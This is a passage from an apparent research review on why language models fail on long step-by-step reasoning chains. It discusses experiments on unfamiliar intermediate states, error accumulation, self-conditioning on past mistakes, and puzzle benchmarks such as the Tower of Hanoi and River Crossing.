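If the average step had been as reliable as it was on three-step problems, the model trained on one-step problems would have solved 77 percent of the nine-step problems instead of 22 percent, and the model trained on three-step chains would have solved 98 percent instead of 79 percent. The extra chances for a mistake in a longer chain don't fully explain these results, so the average step seems to have become less reliable.

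Unfamiliar states are a plausible reason, though this is an inference. A nine-step problem begins with a list of nine operations, and none of the models had seen a list that long in fine-tuning. The sequences can also become longer, since three doublings multiply the length by eight. Accuracy at each position in the chain would help separate these possibilities, but Liang and colleagues report only final accuracy. Long lists should cause mistakes early in the chain, because only three operations are left by the seventh step of nine. Mistakes should come late if long sequences are the problem, though the growing text of the chain could also cause late mistakes.

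One comparison suggests that the choice of training states matters. A model trained on only a tenth of the three-step chains solved 91.9 percent of three-step problems, about the same as the model trained on one-step problems. At seven steps, it solved 58.7 percent and the one-step model solved 36.3 percent. Its training included longer lists of operations, but it also included continuing from one step to the next, which could explain part of the difference. Training on all the three-step chains raised accuracy at seven steps to 88.9 percent, although the lists in the extra chains were no longer than before. Some of the failures on long chains therefore came from steps that the model had learned imperfectly, not from a lack of long examples.

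Liang and colleagues also trained models that saw one of the operations only in one-step problems. On nine-step problems, accuracy ranged from 87.1 percent when that operation was reversing to 66.7 percent when it was doubling, so the models could still handle new combinations of familiar operations most of the time. Doubling is the only operation that lengthens the sequence, so its low accuracy is consistent with long sequences being a problem. But accuracy was nearly as low, at 70.7 percent, for swapping letters, which leaves the length unchanged.

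Accuracy also depends on what the model writes at each step. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the current input from the written steps, average accuracy fell from 96.9 to 95.6 percent on three-step problems and from 85.4 to 67.6 percent on seven-step problems. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points in one case. The full list of operations was presumably still in the prompt, but the model had to infer its position in it. Writing out the remaining operations makes the last three steps of a seven-step problem look much like a three-step problem, as the recursive format did for long sums.

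When Liang and colleagues corrupted 20 percent of the training steps, the models still did about as well at seven steps. For parity, by contrast, Yin and colleagues prove that the tolerable share of corrupted examples shrinks at least as fast as 1/k. The results may differ because Qwen3-4B could probably reverse a list before fine-tuning, whereas the parity model has to learn the secret positions from the training data.

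In an appendix, Liang and colleagues report tests on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B on 30,000 worked solutions from the MetaMathQA dataset, chosen to differ from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer. Training on these instead of randomly chosen solutions lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points for Llama2-7B (from 39.1 percent) and 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B (from 79.2 percent). They take this as evidence that step-by-step reasoning is robust in realistic problems, but it is weak evidence about longer chains. They describe the two datasets as belonging to the same family, and they chose solutions with either unusually many or unusually few steps, so the training chains could be longer than the test chains. Qwen2.5-3B also solved 64.4 percent of the problems before any fine-tuning, so its earlier training probably covered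 many of the relevant states.

### Test lengths between training lengths

A new length within the range of the training lengths need not bring new intermediate results. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, trained models on two lengths and tested them on one in between. In one task, the model finds the longest increasing subsequence of a list, the longest sequence of numbers that can be picked out in order so that each is larger than the last. The training lists had 4 or 16 numbers and the test lists had 10. In another, the model counts the ways to reach the end of a row by moving one, two or three places at a time while avoiding blocked positions. The training lengths were 20 and 40, and the test length was 30.

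| Task and training data | Training lengths | Test length |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequences, answers only | 97% | 14% |
| Subsequences, full chains | 99.5% | 75% |
| Paths, answers only | 83% | 21% |
| Paths, full chains | 100% | 81% |

An appendix explains the advantage of chains by the overlap between them. The solution works through the input from left to right, so the chain for the first ten numbers of a 16-number list is also the beginning of the chain for the whole list. A ten-number problem therefore passes only through intermediate results that could have come up in training. Wang and colleagues give the chance that a test chain matches the beginning of a training chain as

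P_cover = m_2 / (m_3 × k^n_3)

Here m_2 is the number of training sequences of the greater length, m_3 the number of test sequences, k the number of different input symbols and n_3 the test length. They then show that the gap between the training and test distributions when the model trains on chains is at most (1 − P_cover) times the gap when it trains on answers alone.

This formula cannot account for their results. Each position in the path task is either open or blocked, so there are 2^30 possible rows of length 30, which is more than a billion. Even 10 million training rows would match fewer than 1 percent of them, so the formula would guarantee only a negligible reduction in the gap. Yet chains raised accuracy from 21 to 81 percent. (The formula also makes coverage shrink as the test set grows, although the chance that one test chain matches doesn't depend on how many others there are.)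 A better explanation is that the models reused single steps. The number of paths to a position depends only on the counts for the three positions before it and whether the position is blocked, and similar combinations can occur in many different rows.

Accuracy still fell by 19 to 25 points at a length inside the training range, which is more surprising. One possible reason is the layout. The steps come after the whole input, so in a ten-number problem the first step follows the tenth number, while in training it always followed the fourth or the sixteenth. Familiar intermediate results therefore appeared in unfamiliar surrounding text. If so, this is a step-level shift that the overlap argument misses, because that argument is based only on the results and not on the rest of the state.

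The experiment also doesn't test problems longer than any in training. The maximum number of paths rises steeply with row length, so rows of 60 could produce counts far beyond the training range. Longer factors have the same effect on the columns of a multiplication.

Wang and colleagues found that complete chains worked best. Randomly deleting steps from the training chains lowered accuracy at the new length. Without any steps, accuracy reached only about 30 percent, even with 10 million examples. In a third task, the model recovers equations from data and applies them to new values. Repeating the relevant information next to where each step needed it raised accuracy on new problem sizes from 12.6 to 94.7 percent. But accuracy on the training sizes also rose, from 43.6 to 97.4 percent, so the repetition probably helped mainly by making the steps feasible at all.

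### Applying the conditions to natural language

Natural language does not fully meet any of these conditions. Xiao and Liu prove that the conditions are sufficient for generalisation but do not establish which are necessary, so a model may still generalise on a task that violates them, though the proof no longer guarantees it.

The number of possible inputs to a step in English is unlimited. This matters less if a model can reduce many wordings to the same case. "Anna is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Anna's son" support the same conclusion about who Ben's mother is, and a model that treats them alike has far fewer cases to learn. The multiplication model must have made a similar reduction, given how few of its possible inputs it had seen. But a longer problem can lead to a passage that doesn't reduce to a known case. The search for Ruth's ancestors might lead to a baptism entry that names only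 the father, so the model can't take the usual step of reading off the mother's name.

The written state is also often incomplete. In Atom-Task a few lines can hold everything the next step needs, but a chain in ordinary language leaves out background knowledge and facts the writer considers obvious. The model has to supply them, and sometimes it can't. If the chain says only that Ruth's ancestor was Mary Hughes, and two girls of that name lived in the district, the correct next step depends on which one was her ancestor. Liang and colleagues assume that each state determines the correct next step. Where it doesn't, their bound no longer applies, and more training on the same kind of step won't supply the missing fact.

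Natural-language reasoning also has no fixed rule for what comes next. In column addition, the next column is always the one to the left. In a family history, the sentence "Mary Hughes married in 1861" may be needed for one question and irrelevant to another, so a model can't decide whether to use it from a window of surrounding text alone. A model can work around this by writing "next, find Mary's mother", which serves the same purpose as a mark under the next digit. But the marks in Xiao and Liu's formats move according to a rule that a program can follow, while choosing a good subgoal may require considering the whole problem. Their theory also relies on hand-written rules for putting each result back into the text, because they don't know whether a model can learn to do this in general. It covers only problems whose steps form a graph without loops, which in their view excludes some reasoning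 about time and space.

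## What else makes long chains fail?

Unfamiliar states are only one of several reasons why a model might solve fewer problems as chains get longer. Each reason makes a different prediction about per-step accuracy:

- If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, per-step accuracy is the same at step 100 as at step 1.
- If longer context is the problem, per-step accuracy falls as the text builds up, even when every earlier step is correct and the current one is routine.
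- If the model's own past errors are the problem, accuracy falls after mistakes and recovers when someone corrects them.
- If some steps are harder in themselves, accuracy drops at those steps wherever they come in the chain, including on problems of the size used in training.
- If states are unfamiliar, accuracy drops at states missing from training, whether early or late in the chain, and recovers once the training data include them.

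Several of these can act at once.

### Constant error rates

If each step is correct with probability p, whatever came before it, the chance of completing H steps without a mistake is p^H. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance has dropped to a chosen success rate s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has a horizon of 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tiny gains on short tests can mean large gains on long tasks. The formula also implies that a falling success curve alone is not evidence of step-level shift.

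A success rate that falls faster than p^H doesn't by itself show that mistakes cause more mistakes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B, an open model, completed 75.8 percent of short agent tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758^4, or 33.0 percent, but the model completed only 22.2 percent. The paper explains the gap by saying that one mistake tends to lead to another. But the formula already counts a long task as failed once any of its four parts fails, so further mistakes in that task don't lower the success rate. The long tasks may have been harder. Averaged over ten models, success fell only from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, while the formula predicts 34 percent.

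In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a constant failure rate as a starting point for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of getting through two days' work. Ord later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls during a task. A falling rate would count against every explanation in which steps get worse as the chain grows, including the explanation based on unfamiliar states.

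But Zhao (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026) proves that the kind of curve behind this conclusion fits a constant or even a rising failure rate equally well, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, with a half-life of 100 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 minutes on the rest. Its overall success rate drops by 28 percent as task length increases from zero to 10 minutes, but by only 7 percent from 100 to 110 minutes, because almost all the successes at that length come from the easier half. The failure rate therefore seems to fall, even though it is constant within every task.

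Zhao shows that running each task twice gives more information about whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task of twice the length. If the rate rises during the task, two short runs are easier than one long one. Zhao applied this to public data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In one release, the results for all five frontier models pointed to a rising rate, while in a later release they depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. The clearer result could also arise because human time measures a task's difficulty only loosely. Zhao concludes that telling these explanations apart requires experiments on the same task at several lengths.

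### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues built such a task by repeating one simple step. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to the running total and give the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals are 88 and then 57. The model needs no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps.

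Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion each did 100 runs without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were constant, the horizon formula would put it at about 95.5 percent per step, which is lower than its first-turn accuracy.

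Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn results confirm that the rate was not constant. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, and accuracy still fell over successive turns. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar decline for agents, from 58 percent of steps correct in the first third of a run to 44 percent in the last third, but those agents worked from their own histories, including their mistakes.

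To separate the effect of longer context from that of past errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had prepared. When all of these were correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. Larger models lost less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the team raised the share of wrong answers in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, including in the largest models, an effect they call self-conditioning.

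One suggested explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, so a record full of errors makes more errors likely. This could happen even if the record resembles the model's training data, which may include plenty of careless work. Alternatively, the model's own errors may cause a distribution shift, because it has had too little training on continuing correctly from a wrong total. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict lower accuracy after more mistakes.

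Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of producing a likely continuation. The history also left out the models' earlier reasoning, which may have led them to consider each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the team inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Prompting Gemma3 models to write out their steps did not remove self-conditioning. Asking models to check their previous totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and contained arithmetic errors.

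Errors in the context also lower performance on other tasks. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and saw performance drop by 10 to 20 percent. The new errors were similar in structure to the old ones, which fits the idea that models continue a pattern. Telling the models that the earlier attempts were wrong did not fully restore their performance.

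Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words in a single turn and measured how many they could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Among 2025 frontier models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not exceed six steps.

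That last failure resembles the oversized steps of direct multiplication, because the model has to do the whole chain before it writes anything. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, found the same failure on short stories about people gaining, losing and exchanging points. Across 18 models, accuracy was 84.9 percent on single sums but 31.7 percent on stories with three to seven changes. When the models could write out their steps, it rose to 88.0 percent. The 16-token limit on answers caused some of the low scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit the limit on all 140 of the longer stories, so its near-total failure is weak evidence about its ability to keep score.

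### Totals that grow with the chain

The growing size of the running sum could also explain part of the decline, though this is an inference from the task's design, not a result that Sinha and colleagues report. The total starts at 0, so the first turn requires only looking up a number. After that the total tends to move away from zero. Numbers drawn evenly from −99 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 57, and the sum of 100 independent draws would have a standard deviation of about 570. The figure is closer to 800 because the task reuses the same 100 words, so if a dictionary's values don't average to zero, the imbalance accumulates. By turn 100 the total usually has three digits and sometimes four.

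The state therefore gets larger as the chain gets longer, as the column totals do in long multiplication. When accuracy on a fully correct history falls between turn 1 and turn 100, the cause could be the longer context, the larger total, or the change from looking up to adding. The self-conditioning result is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the same turn under different histories.

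Unfamiliarity is still an unlikely explanation. Three-digit additions are surely common in these models' training data, and the largest models handled them almost perfectly. Larger totals may make the step harder for small models by adding digits and carries. But this doesn't seem to be the main cause for Gemma3 12B, because its performance improved when Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns in the context, which left the totals as large as before.

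They also tested each part of the step separately. Over many turns, models stayed nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding two given numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up. A growing context can't be the whole problem, because the history also grew in the look-up test.

### Carrying a value and processing a record

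*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) measured several parts of a step within the same run. The model keeps a ledger of 400 records, each with a short code and two numbers. For every record, it writes how many it has processed so far, copies the code in capitals and adds the two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it reports a duplicate instead of the sum. Serval tested Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning in 20 runs and kept the model's own answers in the history.

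The counter was correct in all 8,000 steps, which shows that a number can grow steadily along a chain without causing errors if the rule is simple enough. This is consistent with the running-sum results, since the counter goes up by one each time while the running sum requires a look-up and a two-digit addition. The error rate for copying and adding stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent per step in every part of the run, although the data don't rule out a modest increase.

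The model got worse at recognizing duplicates, with the chance of a first error per step rising from 0.19 percent in the first half of the run to 1.1 percent in the second. But the task also changed, since repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps earlier could occur only late. Repeats 5 or 40 steps apart occurred in both halves and were no harder in the second, which an average over all late steps would have hidden. The model missed 7 of 120 such repeats in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. The other late errors were false alarms, where the model reported a new code as a duplicate. These rose from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones.

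Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The counter went wrong in all 20 runs, while errors in copying and adding did not measurably increase. In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's answers so that its counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. Every later line is wrong when scored against the true count, although the model still correctly adds one each time. To see that the model has made no new mistake, we have to compare each line with the previous one.

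A further test put the irrelevant text back and added a short reminder of the last correct count before each record. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the counter failed in 19 runs, so the reminder's extra length doesn't explain why it worked. However, the reminder came from a program that had the correct count, and few real tasks can provide one.

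Larger and less predictable values don't necessarily make chains fail either. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on computing MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code. The computation takes 196 tool calls over 64 rounds. The tools do the arithmetic, and the model passes four large numbers from one call to the next. These numbers look random and differ for every input, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. With the main provider, it got the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that produced one, or 62 percent. At 99 percent accuracy per call, the formula predicts 14 percent. The 62 percent figure somewhat overstates the model's reliability, because it excludes another 71 runs, some of them abandoned development runs, that never produced a code.

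Most failures came from putting the four numbers in the wrong order or from skipping or repeating a call. In seven runs the model skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which is hard to explain by independent errors. The model also did far worse without its earlier reasoning in the context, usually failing within the first 24 calls. A smaller context helped Gemma3 12B with its running sum, however, so the effect of removing text evidently depends on which text is removed.

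### A few steps that always fail

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) removed the history altogether. Models solved two puzzles, taken from earlier tests of how reasoning models cope with longer problems, one move at a time. Each move started from a new prompt with the rules, a winning strategy and the current position, so neither the length of the history nor mistakes in it could cause errors.

In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them. Swapping the two colors by sliding and jumping takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It solved 14 percent of puzzles at n = 11 and none at n = 12.

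A common remedy is to ask the model for each move several times and take a vote, which raised success to 76 percent at n = 11 but only 16 percent at n = 12. Voting works when errors are occasional and random. If a model gets a step right 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a large enough vote almost always picks the wrong answer. One such step is enough to block the entire task, however reliable the others are, yet it would barely lower the average per-step accuracy.

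When the isolated attempts disagree, Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. It then takes a vote among the predictions for the current move. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 100 percent of puzzles at n = 11, 56 percent at n = 12 and 76 percent at n = 13.

It is less clear why some steps are hard. The models usually chose the right move but wrote down the resulting position wrongly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini dropped a checker from a long block of red ones, while GPT-5.2 added a checker to a long block of blue ones. Blocks this long appear only in larger puzzles, just as some column totals appear only in larger multiplications. But transformers are also known to have difficulty copying long strings of identical symbols, which would make these steps hard even if the blocks were familiar. In the other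 puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, every disc has its own number, and o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8 percent on every move for up to 12 discs. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but they have not tested this. If the errors disappeared on equally long rows of numbered checkers, repetition would be the more likely cause.

The board position alone doesn't determine how hard a step is. Different models failed at largely different steps, which could reflect their training or their design. The preceding moves are also part of the state, and they made one move at n = 15 easier for GPT-5.2. It got that move right 50 percent of the time when it started from that position, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier.

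### Tests that would isolate unfamiliar states

In the running sum, an experimenter could separate the effect of the state from that of the history. Starting the total at 600 instead of 0 would give a large total at turn 2, after almost no history, and choosing words that bring the total back towards 0 by turn 99 would give a small one late in the chain. If accuracy depended on the size of the total, the state would be the cause, whereas if it depended on the turn, the history would be.

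*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with ChatGPT on a task that involves keeping track of a changing situation. The model did better when it started from a state that normally arises only after several changes than when it went through all the changes itself, so the complexity of the later states did not fully explain the decline. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) instead varies the states, by adding more people to a line or moving them by large numbers that are less likely to have occurred in training. The problem with this test is that larger numbers can be harder as well as rarer.

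The opposite test uses steps that stay familiar however long the chain gets. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and the reverse) in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. There are only four cases, but the models averaged 37.8 percent correct. The scoring is strict, since one missing letter puts everything after it out of place.

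Amit and colleagues changed earlier letters in the output and found that the next letter was less likely to be right when there were more errors. Errors across the whole output mattered more than those in the last ten letters. They also estimated a separate effect of length, nearly all of which had appeared by about the 67th letter. So accuracy can fall along a chain even though the rule for each step stays the same.

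When a model acts on something outside its own text, a fair test of corrected prefixes has to restore both the written history and the environment. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, for example, an edited history may mention a file that no longer exists. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the two for this reason.

The table sets out what each test would show. The most direct is to train on the missing states.

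| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that points to unfamiliar states | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, varied state | Keeps the number of steps and the amount of text the same, but starts from common or rare states | Accuracy is lower from the rare states | Rare states may also be harder, so the steps need to be equally difficult |
| Corrected prefixes | Replaces earlier steps with correct ones, as Sinha and colleagues did, and restores the environment | Accuracy still falls as problems get harder | Longer context or harder steps |
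| Familiar states late in a chain | Returns to a common state after many steps | Accuracy recovers at that step, despite the long history | The common state may also be easier |
| Late states early in a chain | Starts from a state that normally comes late, as in *Beyond Surface Alignment* | Accuracy is low from the first step | The step may be hard in itself, or too large for one pass |
| Training on the missing states | Adds examples of the rare states and keeps the total amount of training the same | Accuracy recovers at those states and changes little elsewhere | Practice may also help with hard steps, so a control group needs equal practice on hard but familiar ones |

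## Do large language models extend short chains to long ones?

Large language models can extend short chains to much longer ones, but how well depends on how they learned the task. Models fine-tuned on a narrow range of lengths often fail at all lengths outside that range, while a large model given a few short examples in its prompt may solve problems that take many more steps. Both often fail on long problems, and only some of these failures involve unfamiliar states.

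### Fine-tuning and examples in the prompt

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested Google's LaMDA models on two tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a row of 0s and 1s and decides whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In the other, it reads a short program in which every line sets a true-or-false variable, then gives the value of the last variable.

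Models fine-tuned on answers alone were nearly perfect at the training lengths but got worse quickly on longer problems. For parity, the training rows had 10 to 21 digits and the test rows had up to 40. A model with 64 billion parameters did little better on longer rows than one with 244 million. In a further test, every row had 30 digits and only the number of 1s varied. Models trained on rows with 10 to 20 ones were perfect within that range and on average no better than guessing outside it. They had apparently learned to count all the 1s at once instead of updating a running result, so a larger count was new to them. On the programs, the models could handle extra lines if the longest chain of dependent lines was no longer than in training.

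Models fine-tuned to write out the running result still failed on longer rows, although writing it out should have solved this problem because the result is only ever odd or even. Whenever a row was longer than any they had trained on, they made mistakes even in the early steps, at positions well within the training range, so a buildup of earlier errors can't explain these mistakes. The running result and the rule for updating it were familiar, but the model had to find the next digit in a longer row. Padding the text so that lengths and positions matched helped only partly, and Anil and colleagues concluded that the main problem was distraction by the other digits. The task therefore does produce a step-level shift, though it comes from the length of the problem and not from a new intermediate result.

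Examples in the prompt worked better. The team rephrased parity as a story about coin flips and gave the largest model, with 128 billion parameters, a few short worked examples. Without fine-tuning, it could follow a three-flip example to write a correct 20-step solution. When the team fine-tuned this model with examples in every prompt, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the chain, so its final accuracy fell only because longer chains had more steps. After fine-tuning without examples, the error rate jumped on sequences of flips longer than those in training.

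The programs were harder. Including examples in the fine-tuning prompts made little difference on them, perhaps because the model was initially weak at the task and had to learn it during fine-tuning.

### Letter transformations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters to avoid uncertainty about earlier training. One operation shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A two-step problem specifies two operations, and its solution shows the string after the first operation and then the answer.

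Models trained only on two-step problems solved new two-step problems but failed on problems with one or three steps. A decline in accuracy with length can't explain the failure on one-step problems, since a shorter chain has fewer places to go wrong. After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until their chains were as long as those in training.

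The models also did poorly on new combinations of familiar operations. After training on three of the four possible pairs, they were tested on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. They always wrote the first step correctly but got the answer only 0.01 percent of the time. In training, they had performed this operation as a second step only after the other operation. Their second step evidently depended on the whole problem, which remains visible to the model and is part of the state. In Atom-Task, by contrast, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B usually handled new combinations.

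Drawing about 0.015 percent of the fine-tuning data from the missing combination was enough to fix the problem. This is what one would expect if unfamiliarity caused the failure, though a comparison with equal training on the old combinations would strengthen the case.

Zhao and colleagues also give a bound on the average loss on test problems:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Two-step and three-step problems never overlap, so Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. No loss can exceed B, so the bound holds whether a model solves every three-step problem or none of them, and it doesn't imply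 that models will fail at new lengths.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that we can learn little about large reasoning models from a model with only about 600,000 parameters. He adds that the task requires only computation. Its chains leave no room to change direction, as a reasoning model can when it writes "wait" and tries another approach.

A later version of the study addresses the point about size by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. After fine-tuning on two-step problems, LLaMA and Qwen both solved 100 percent of new two-step problems but no one-step problems. On three-step problems, LLaMA solved none and Qwen solved 0.26 percent.

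But both models learned the notation from these examples alone, since their answers before fine-tuning were random. Every example had two steps, so nothing in the examples indicated that a solution could have more or fewer. The experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning can produce a rigid habit even in a fairly large model. It is much weaker evidence about a model that has seen chains of many lengths and gets its instructions in plain English.

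### Puzzles with more pieces

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, without fine-tuning them, on four puzzles that can be made larger: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World and River Crossing. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

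Accuracy fell to nearly zero above a certain size in every puzzle. Models that reasoned at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed at larger sizes than their counterparts without such reasoning. Near the point of failure they also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. The algorithm was the standard recursive method for the Tower of Hanoi and a trial-and-error search for Checkers Jumping, so in Checkers Jumping the model still had to find the right moves.

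In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. A long list of moves can exceed the output limit, and one model had stopped partway through a Hanoi solution, with a note that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they did very well in a few trials, so they could evidently produce the method. But a short program replaces a list of 32,767 moves, so this doesn't show that the models could carry out the moves themselves.

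Output limits can't explain most of the failures. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disc solution fits in 64,000 tokens, but most models failed before nine discs. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves for eight discs, and about 100 of the 1,023 moves for ten. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) set a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

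*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. The model still had difficulty at around eight discs. Two copies taking turns did worse, having difficulty from four discs onwards. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

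A constant error rate per move could produce such a sharp drop, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. At 99.5 percent accuracy per move, a model would solve 53 percent of puzzles with seven discs, 28 percent with eight, 8 percent with nine and fewer than 1 percent with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) kept the puzzle at ten discs and varied the number of opening moves it asked for. It also shuffled the labels on the discs so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

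A constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results, however. If the first mistake typically came around move 45, the model would solve only 50 to 60 percent of five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its accuracy on early moves must therefore have been lower when there were more discs. It failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with ten, even though the first 63 moves of the shortest solution are the same in both puzzles. Those 63 moves are also the complete solution for six discs.

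The moves were therefore no less familiar in the larger puzzle, but there were more discs, and the model may have planned its answer differently. The required format may also have made the steps too large, because it listed only the moves. Lawsen notes that models usually went straight to the final list without writing out the positions. A model then has to work out where every disc is from all the moves so far. When Pushkin and Abbé supplied the current position before every move, o4-mini made few errors even with 12 discs.

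Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out chance errors by having DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. It then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2 percent under random sampling. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause of the failures. But a model that always chooses its most likely token can still make occasional mistakes, and more moves give it more chances to make one.

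### Rare puzzles and repetitive ones

Models failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings, and could go wrong as early as the fourth. The same models could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple suspect that the models had rarely seen larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are scarce on the web, but they did not measure this. Lawsen's explanation is that the next Hanoi move is easy to determine, while some other puzzles require a search.

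The Apple team's original tests also included puzzles with no solution. A boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across, and Lawsen pointed out that the models scored zero on these puzzles anyway. The team later restricted the analysis to five pairs or fewer.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable river-crossing puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three people, but it reliably got 100 pairs across when the boat held four. A puzzle with 100 pairs is presumably much rarer on the web than one with three pairs, so the rarity of the whole puzzle can't be the main source of difficulty.

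A simple routine would explain the result. One pair takes a second pair across, returns without them, and fetches the next. Everyone stays with their own partner throughout, so the rule is never broken, and the 100 pairs need 197 crossings. Each crossing is much like the last, as with the columns of a long sum. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split them up and check the rule each time.

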